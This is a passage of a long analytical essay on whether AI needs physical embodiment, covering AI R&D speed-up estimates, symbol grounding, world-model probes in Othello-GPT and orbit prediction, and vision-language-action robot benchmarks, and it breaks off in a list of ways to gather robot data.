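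*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would reach about 12 hours in November 2026, nineteen months after o3's release. It would reach about 49 hours if it doubled every four months, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both projections exceed a working day, and leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

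To finish a task like this, a model has to keep track of its goal, find its own mistakes and change its approach when something fails. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's slides, which describe LLM-based agents as having "no reasoning" and no way to imagine the effects of their actions. An agent can, however, compensate for poor foresight by running its program and reading the error message. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model works remarkably well for software, where an agent, unlike a robot carrying six glasses, can inspect nearly everything, think without anything changing in the meantime and restore an earlier version.

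METR's original tasks all involved software or research, and METR warned in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI's abilities differ greatly between types of task. Those abilities also differ within office work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

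These failures weaken the first step of the research-first argument, because they involve work that people do at a computer. But they don't obviously support the embodied view, since it is unclear why handling cups would make anyone better at designing a test of AI. The failures fit Narayanan's emphasis on checkable answers better, because reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains where a program can check the answers.

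### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The second step of the argument has some direct evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

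Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for the researchers. Models improve because companies use more computing and because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods supplied a share $s$ of the earlier growth and the growth in computing hasn't changed. To double the total, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

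$$\frac{1+s}{s}.$$

This is 3 if $s$ is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour $L$ and experiments $E$ matter equally, progress is proportional to $\sqrt{L}\sqrt{E}$. With $E$ fixed, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

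Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen that evidence either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a smaller experiment that is easier to interpret but shows less. People spent eight hours trying to make a training program run faster, each with one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study covered only one task, whose result can be measured by timing the program, and it did not compare people using AI with people working alone.

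Cotra's formula can also be used to estimate how much AI researchers could help with robotics, with $E$ now standing for trials with real robots. Ten times as much research labour would speed up progress by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, if the number of trials stayed the same. If trials mattered more, so that progress was proportional to $L^{0.2}E^{0.8}$, the factor would be only 1.6. These weights are guesses, but they show how robots could lag well behind even if the third step is true. The delay would be shorter if simulations could replace most physical trials, since $E$ would then grow with computing.

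In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams is less sure, and suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Many robotics tasks are easy to test, but each attempt takes a long time. For example, a camera can usually show whether a table is clear, but if clearing it takes ten minutes, a million attempts would take one robot 19 years, or a thousand robots a week, not counting the time to lay the table again.

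### Why "language-only" is out of date

People on both sides still call these systems language models, although most also learn from pictures. In a common design, the software cuts an image into small patches and a network turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes in the same sequence as the words. The model can therefore learn from a photograph of a cup on a tray as well as from a written description, although it usually has far less training data from moving the cup.

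Models can also use tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. For example, if a model submits a flawed proof to the proof checker Lean, the output shows which step failed. When developers use such results for reinforcement learning, the model learns from the consequences of its own actions, and no human wrote those consequences down in advance.

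LeCun's comparison between an LLM's data and a child's leaves out what a system can learn from millions of attempts to satisfy a checker. The evidence of 2026 is also harder to use in the argument about bodies, because a system that produces a successful proof may have learned from such attempts as well as from text, so the proof no longer shows what text alone can teach. The defensible claim is that reasoning can advance a very long way without physical experience.

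### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, take a middle position in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They agree with LeCun that imitating human text isn't enough, but the experience they want AI to have can be digital.

Silver and Sutton's main argument is that a system can't easily get beyond human knowledge by copying it. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. To do better than its sources, a model would have to make predictions, act and find out what happened. They therefore want agents to learn continuously over long periods, and to judge success by measurable results instead of a person's opinion of their answers.

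Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. It had no body, but the checker could still show when it was wrong. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to operate computers, telescopes and laboratory robots through software. Brooks had no interest in typed input and output, and would have denied that much of this was experience. LeCun would probably agree with more of it, since they also suggest that an agent could use a world model to predict the results of its actions. But their approach centres on reinforcement learning, which he advises his colleagues to abandon in most cases.

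The results of 2026 fit this position well, since AI has advanced fastest where a computer can give it quick, exact feedback. Human text still seems to matter more than the essay's title suggests. AlphaProof needed human proofs to get started, and Alpöge's work with Claude built on a large mathematical literature. The essay also can't establish how far digital experience helps with physical tasks, since an agent could check a billion proofs without learning how firmly to hold an egg.

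### The object on the table

Some of LeCun's specific predictions about text models have failed. The best known comes from a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even one as advanced as "GPT-5000".

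GPT-4 could easily answer such questions a little over a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). It probably hadn't memorised the answer from the interview, because most of its training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 could take images as input, so its success doesn't strictly prove that text was enough. But LeCun chose the example because he wrongly thought such systems could never answer it, however large they became.

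His mistake was to assume that a model can learn only what some text explains. Many sentences are easier to predict if you know that things move with whatever is carrying them. In a novel, a waiter stumbles and the glasses slide off his tray, or cups rattle on a trolley as someone wheels it down a corridor. No author has to state the rule, but a model that works it out will predict the next word better in thousands of stories.

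LeCun posed another physical puzzle in March 2023. Seven gears stand in a ring, each touching its two neighbours. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none of them can move. GPT-4 got this wrong at first, but it answered correctly when a user told it to think step by step and added that LeCun doubted its abilities. So one wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge it needs.

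In his April slides, LeCun asks why AI, when it first sees a new problem, can't solve it by searching for a solution. OpenAI's mathematical results are examples of AI doing roughly this. Nobody had solved the problems before, so the model can't have copied the solutions from its training data. LeCun's criticism may still be right for problems where the system can't tell whether it is getting closer to an answer.

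The original table example also has a harder version that text models haven't passed. An object resting on a level table keeps up with it only if the table's acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$a \le \mu g,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and $\mu$ measures the grip between the two surfaces. If $\mu$ is 0.4, the object starts to slip when the acceleration exceeds about 3.9 metres per second squared. An LLM can explain this formula and do the calculation. A robot has to estimate $\mu$ for a particular plate on a particular table, perhaps by noticing that the table is wet, and then control its push accordingly. Knowing the rule is only a small part of that skill.

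### The house cat

In 2026 LeCun no longer argues that LLMs will fail exams or simple questions about tables. Dina reports him saying in July that they handle sequences of symbols well. In his slides, he treats this success as a special case, saying that predicting the next item works for discrete symbols but not for continuous and noisy data. He adds that any house cat can plan highly complex actions, while the intelligence of current robots doesn't "come anywhere close".

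His demand for physical skill predates the Riemann proof. The slides date from April, and his 2022 paper already compared machines with teenage drivers. His claim about text models has changed, though. In 2022 he said they would never know certain facts about the physical world, and in 2026 he emphasises that robots can't act on such facts. The newer claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't make the earlier one correct.

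Even if symbol sequences are a special case, they include computer programs, contracts, published science and most of the work that people do from home. A system limited to them could still transform a large part of the economy. LeCun's claim is easier to defend if he means only that success with symbols is weak evidence of success with cameras and motors.

Comparing a robot with a cat is a rather poor test of this, because it also compares their bodies. A robot that can't jump onto a fence may have motors that are too weak, whatever its software has learned. A fairer test would be to see how well the same robot does when a person operates it by remote control. A sufficiently capable program should be able to do whatever a person can do with the robot's cameras and arms. People controlling robot arms have recorded thousands of successful tasks for collections such as DROID, including many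 that programs still fail in unfamiliar rooms. On those tasks, at least, the hardware is good enough, and LeCun is right that the robots lack the intelligence.

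## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

A language model can write correct sentences about cups without ever having seen or held one. Many defenders of the necessity claim say that its words therefore have no meaning of their own, and that this will eventually limit what it can do. Researchers can now test parts of this argument by looking inside trained networks.

### The Chinese dictionary

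The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up a word leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though they might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language from the dictionary alone, and he argues that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as that learner.

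His argument has three premises:

1. A word means something to a system only if something connects it to what it is about, such as actual horses.
2. A purely symbolic system has nothing to go on except the shapes of its symbols and their relations to one another.
3. Relations among symbols can't supply the missing connection.

One can reject the first premise by saying that a word's meaning is just its role among other words, though this is more plausible for "therefore" than for "horse". The second premise was true of the hand-written programs of the time, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing only those. He hoped that neural networks would connect names to things by learning from sensory input. But a network trained only on text gets no sensory input, so the problem he raised seems to apply to it too.

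The third premise is the most doubtful. The text of the internet contains far more relations between words than a dictionary does, perhaps so many that only one way of matching the words to the world fits them all.

In Harnad's own solution, only some elementary words need a direct connection to experience, and the others inherit theirs from these. For example, someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then identify a zebra at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large this elementary vocabulary has to be. To pass Harnad's test, a system has to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, though he accepts that passing wouldn't prove it had any subjective experience of meaning.

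People often confuse this with philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines following rules for answering Chinese questions without understanding any Chinese, and concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, in his view, adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". If he is right, a computer-controlled robot understands no more than a chatbot does.

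### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply Harnad's worry to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn this relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus gets through small talk easily. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with praise, but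 it couldn't build one because it doesn't know which objects are coconuts. Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this point.

Besides the definition of meaning, the story assumes that the messages contain too little information to reveal what the words refer to, and that a system's lack of this knowledge will eventually show in conversation. The second assumption now seems less plausible. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but chatbots now answer such questions sensibly.

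Bender and Koller argued that more text would make no difference, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model can also learn rules that no text states, as LeCun's example of the table showed. It can apply those rules to new questions, though it might still be unable to tell which object is a stick.

A defender of current chatbots can reply that they also learn from pictures and feedback, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. This reply is fair because Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They also accept that a collection of computer programs might provide partial grounding if it included tests pairing inputs with correct outputs and the learner could recognise those tests.

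They also cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn an object's name best when an adult is paying attention to it with them. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show what a different kind of learner could get from trillions of words.

A less famous example in the same paper is a better test of the third premise. A model is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller think it could not then answer a question about how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping, because nothing in the training connects the words to the pictures. But if words and pictures had the same internal structure, a system might be able to line them up, as a person can match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline.

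### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

A board game provides a simple test of whether a network can work out a hidden situation from symbols. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the state of the whole board.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. The model was given no rules or pictures, and no information that the squares formed a grid. After training, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It wasn't simply recalling games, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the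 four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02 per cent.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a much smaller program designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. This one classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so training had made the state of the board much easier to read.

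This alone doesn't show that the network uses the board to choose moves. You might be able to tell from a shop's receipts whether it rained, because umbrella sales rise in wet weather, but the till doesn't use the weather for anything. A powerful probe could also work out the board from the list of moves by itself, so it helps to compare a trained network with an untrained one.

Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different disc on one square. If the network used this record of the board, its next moves should suit the altered position. In 1,000 cases, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 expected if it had ignored the change. For positions that could never occur in a legal game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is very good evidence that the record affects the moves.

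*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether they are black or white. This makes sense because the moves reveal who owns each disc but not its colour. The network recovered the structure of the game from symbols alone, though it had no way to learn what an Othello set looks like.

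### Matching words with pictures

Language models contain richer structures of this kind. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Mostafa Abdou and others that BERT, an early language model, arranges colour words in a way that resembles how humans perceive the colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes on LLMs to recover a map of the world from place names, and to place people and events in time. These results show that the information is available in the models but, as with any probe, don't show that the models use it.

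In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on the same model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If so, a network trained on text could learn much the same model of the world as one trained on photographs.

Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, a vision network finds the $k$ pictures most similar to the picture, and a language model finds the $k$ captions most similar to the caption. The score is the overlap,

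$$s = \frac{|N_{\text{image}} \cap N_{\text{text}}|}{k},$$

averaged over all the pairs. They used $k = 10$ and found that better language models scored higher.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agreement is much rougher than this suggests. With the original 1,024 pairs, one language model and one vision network scored 0.135, so they shared between one and two of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. When the researchers searched among 15 million pairs instead, the score fell to 0.008. Two language models, or two vision networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in searches among a million or more items.

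In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, so the two networks agree. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their matches differ even though both are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement score stayed stable. The networks therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models, when ranked by tests of reasoning, no longer follow the trend that Huh and colleagues reported.

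Some similarity between networks may also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity to each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. This comparison doesn't include vision networks, but it is a good reason not to trust a high score by itself.

Two papers from late 2026 are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that under certain conditions, separate models of text and images learn the same representation up to a rotation, much as the LeJEPA theorem allows a rotation between a representation and the real variables. The main condition is that the text and images depict the same underlying states. Ordinary captions don't quite meet this condition, since they rarely give details such as the exact pose of a car.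 The researchers also trained a 109-million-parameter text JEPA on the text accompanying 940 million web images. Its representations agreed with those of vision networks more closely than a 72-billion-parameter language model's did (0.184 against 0.154), so the kind of text and the method of training can matter more than size.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how representations affect a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the internal change that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used some of the words to calculate a rotation that maps these changes from a text-only model to one that also accepts images. They then rotated the text-only model's change for a word and added it to the second model's representation of one region of a picture. The second model identified a different object in that region. This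 is stronger evidence than a probe provides, although the second model was trained on text as well as pictures, which makes the match less surprising.

Text alone can leave the rotation undetermined. If each word's representation has 1,000 numbers and the match is otherwise perfect, 1,000 suitable pairs of words and pictures are enough to determine the rotation, which then matches every other word to its pictures. This is close to Harnad's idea that a few elementary words can ground the rest. It also weakens Bender and Koller's conclusion about the unlabelled photographs, because a small number of labels might be enough. According to Koepke and colleagues, some researchers have matched words and images without any labels, but only in restricted settings such as collections with 100 categories.

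### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict a situation well without understanding it, though Othello-GPT might give the opposite impression. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are hardly ever full.

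The researchers then trained networks on directions between intersections in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys it hadn't seen, and a probe could identify its current intersection 91 per cent of the time. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same next turns, but the network treated such routes alike in only about 10 per cent of cases.

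The researchers tested how the network handled detours by sometimes replacing its next turn with the legal turn it rated lowest. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The probe had found the right intersection, but the network couldn't reliably use that information to find another route.

A network trained on random routes did much better, still producing valid routes more than 90 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns. But when they reconstructed its map from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Training data had the same effect in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the new tests and one trained on championship games failed them. This fits the advice of Klindt and colleagues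 to collect data for JEPAs through something close to random wandering.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. To see whether it had learned Newton's law, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Gravity should follow

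$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law.

The same paper complicates the Othello result. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and the networks often gave different answers for identical boards. A network trained to reconstruct the board sometimes got discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal moves. The network had kept enough information about the board for its original task, but that isn't always enough for a new task.

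But a network can predict orbits without Newton's law, as Johannes Kepler did by fitting ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that a few design choices explain the failure. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, which carried no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. A probe could then read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from a network given 100 earlier positions, and the force almost perfectly from one given only two. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

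So a network may learn a coherent model that isn't the one a physicist hoped for. But Liu and colleagues haven't fully answered Vafa, because they relied on probes and didn't repeat the test on new tasks. Their simulations were also simpler than Vafa's.

These failures don't particularly support the embodied view. A planet's coordinates are measurements of the physical world, and the network still missed the law behind them. The video generators also learned from data about the physical world, and they got grasping wrong. Such data doesn't guarantee a good model of the world.

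### What blind people know about colour

Studying people blind from birth is one way to test how much language can teach someone about things they have never sensed. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many know red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can reason about why things have certain colours. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, their judgements of how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are to one another can be almost indistinguishable from those of sighted people.

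Blind and sighted people's concepts still differ in some ways, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour has no function. We would expect this if people learn colours partly from explanations, since there is a reason stop signs are red but usually no reason for a mug's colour.

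This evidence counts strongly against the idea that understanding a word requires the sense that detects what it describes. It doesn't show that a learner could do without any senses, since blind people still have the others. They may understand colour the way Harnad's learner understands zebras, by building on other words they have connected to experience. An LLM trained only on text has no such words to build on.

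### How much contact with the world is enough

No experiment here suggests that a system needs its own body to understand language. Othello-GPT formed a usable record of a board it had never seen, and text-only models place colours and cities in roughly the right relations to one another. Blind people learn a lot about colour from others. These results would be hard to explain if a particular body were essential.

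Contact with the world is still necessary. A text-only model relies on what people with senses have written down, and it can't pick out a coconut in a photograph because nothing in its training connects words to patterns of light.

The necessity claim therefore survives only in a mild form, that to recognise the things its words are about, a system needs some contact with them. Recorded pictures can provide that contact, and only some of the words may need it directly. Most leading language models already train on captioned images, so they meet this condition at least for visible things. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some aspects of meaning. But captioned images don't supply the touch recordings that Brooks says are missing.

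## Whether progress in language models carries over to robots

A model can learn from captioned pictures what the word "mug" refers to, but a robot also has to learn how to move its motors to pick one up. Most developers now try to teach this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained first on text and pictures from the web and then on recordings of robots at work. If the web training improves the robot's movements as well as its understanding of instructions, each better language model should bring capable robots closer. Otherwise, progress will depend on getting more robot recordings, which are still very scarce.

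### From RT-2 to π0.7

Google DeepMind made the approach popular with RT-2 in 2023. The company started with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, and trained it to respond with movements. It divided the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves left, into 256 steps and represented each step with a token. The model could then control an arm the same way it wrote a sentence, by producing a sequence of tokens. In situations missing from its robot data, RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1.

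Generating movements one token at a time is slow. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 makes one to three decisions a second, and a smaller version about five. The delay grows with the length of the movement. A two-armed robot may need 14 numbers for each step, so a 50-step movement at one token per number would take 700 passes through the network.

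Newer VLAs avoid this by producing a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, all at once. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence does it:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, along with a few earlier frames taken a second apart. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes the images and a written prompt.
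3. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the larger network's internal numbers. It starts with 50 steps of random movement and refines them in five passes.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so this happens two or three times a second.

Video generators turn noise into pictures by much the same method. If $A$ is the chunk, each of the five passes changes it by

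$$A \leftarrow A + \tfrac{1}{5}\,v(A, o, C),$$

where $o$ stands for the images and joint positions, $C$ for the prompt, and $v$ for the direction of change that the action expert supplies. The random start lets the network choose one good movement, such as reaching round a glass on the left, instead of averaging several and knocking the glass over.

Besides the task, the prompt for π0.7 can name the next step ("pick up the peeler"), ask for a certain speed and quality, and specify that the robot should make no mistakes. The training recordings carry the same labels, so the network learns what good and bad attempts look like. When the researchers added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, the model kept improving if the recordings had labels but could get worse if they didn't.

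The prompt can include a generated picture of how the scene should look in a few seconds. Ai and colleagues call the picture generator a world model, but in the strict sense a world model predicts the result of a particular movement, and this generator works from a written instruction instead.

Web training could help most with knowing which object to move and what the result should look like. In one test, π0.7 was asked for the object "I would use to eat soup". A model that already knows what a spoon is for doesn't need a recorded robot demonstration with those words. Web training helps much less with how hard to press a sponge. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions for moving your arm while you clean a greasy pan, because it's something everyone knows how to do but can't explain.

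### Keys, shirts and a sweet potato

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as turning a sock inside out and opening a door with a key. He expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks and used it to further train its existing model, π0.6. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, so completing a challenge did not mean that a robot could do it reliably. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the company's robot, one of them because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

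Ai and colleagues tested π0.7, the next model, without extra training for each task. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than earlier models. They also had it fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although none of its laundry recordings came from those arms. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who were also new to folding shirts with these arms. On the smaller robot that supplied most of the folding data, operators tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. With the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better, instead of copying the tilted grip in its training data.

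A person can also talk π0.7 through a new job. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it made good progress when someone gave it the steps one at a time. A second model, trained on such instructions without any new recordings of movements, could then direct the robot about as well as the person had. Dividing a task into steps is the part of planning that LeCun's 2022 design leaves open, and here this is done largely through language.

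Ai and colleagues put the success rate at above 90 per cent for many familiar tasks and at 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar ones. They add that with so many recordings, it is hard to be sure which tasks are truly unfamiliar.

### Tests that the developers did not design

Success rates drop sharply when somebody else chooses the task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons made in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using the objects available and ran two systems on it, one after the other, without knowing which was which. Five of the eight systems were VLAs trained on data from the same type of robot. The other three were the general models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

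No system succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its trials in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening and closing things. The systems succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but 0.4 per cent of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. MolmoAct2, which several of the same researchers had helped to develop, had the best record of the VLAs. Their involvement probably didn't affect the result much, since the operators didn't know which system they were watching.

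VLAs do much better when trained on the exact task. In the second part of the study, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best on two of the four robots. The table compares its results with those from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with harder tasks such as plugging in a charger and taking apart Lego.

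| Test of π0.5 | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | YAM, two arms | 94% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Franka, one arm | 84% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SO-101, a cheap single arm | 78% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | ARX X5, two arms | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | Piper, two arms | 22% |
| Chen and colleagues | Piper X, two arms | 3% |

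Its average on RoboDojo's 18 real tasks was 12.8 per cent, the best of the ten VLAs and similar systems that Chen and colleagues tried on real robots. Expert operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time. Although they had practised while helping to record the training data, their success shows that the arms and cameras are good enough for all 18 tasks, so the failures come from the software.

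Most of the failures involve a lack of precision or a failure to detect that something has gone wrong. In ten trials of each task, π0.5 stacked bowls six times and never plugged in the charger. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, MolmoAct2 at least almost closed a laptop in 24 of 25 trials but closed it completely in only seven. In a simulated task with a key, many systems failed to line the key up but made the inserting motion anyway. Small changes to the scene also lowered performance sharply. One VLA, Hy-Embodied-0.5, had the best overall results in RoboDojo's simulator, but its score on one group of tasks fell from 22.0 to 1.6 when the researchers changed the lighting, background and clutter.

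So a high score on practised tasks is weak evidence of how well a model will do on new ones, as *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) also argues. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was the worst of the five VLAs without practice and the best with it, though the two parts of the study used different tasks. Neither benchmark included π0.7 or Gemini Robotics, a VLA that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 and based on its Gemini language model. Evidence about those systems still comes mainly from their developers.

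### Two hundred thousand hours of text for each hour of robot data

Robot data is scarce because somebody usually has to operate a robot to produce it. The public datasets that Zholus and colleagues combined for RoboJEPA hold only 6,692 hours of recorded actions, 482 of them from a simulator. LeCun estimates that reading an LLM's training text would take 400,000 years, which is about 1.3 billion hours, or roughly 200,000 hours for each hour of this robot data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar comparison in 2025 and called the difference a "100,000-year data gap".

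Expressing the gap as reading time makes it vivid but doesn't measure how much data a robot needs. Learning to clear a table doesn't take a billion hours of practice. The demonstrations in Nguyen and colleagues' study were short, and 100 of them probably took less than three hours per task. The difficulty comes from the large number of tasks in a household and the differences between households.

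Developers are trying several ways to get more data:

- **Remote control.** This produces the most useful recordings but is expensive. If 10,000 people each operated a robot for 2,000 hours a year, they would need 65 years to reach 1.3 billion hours.
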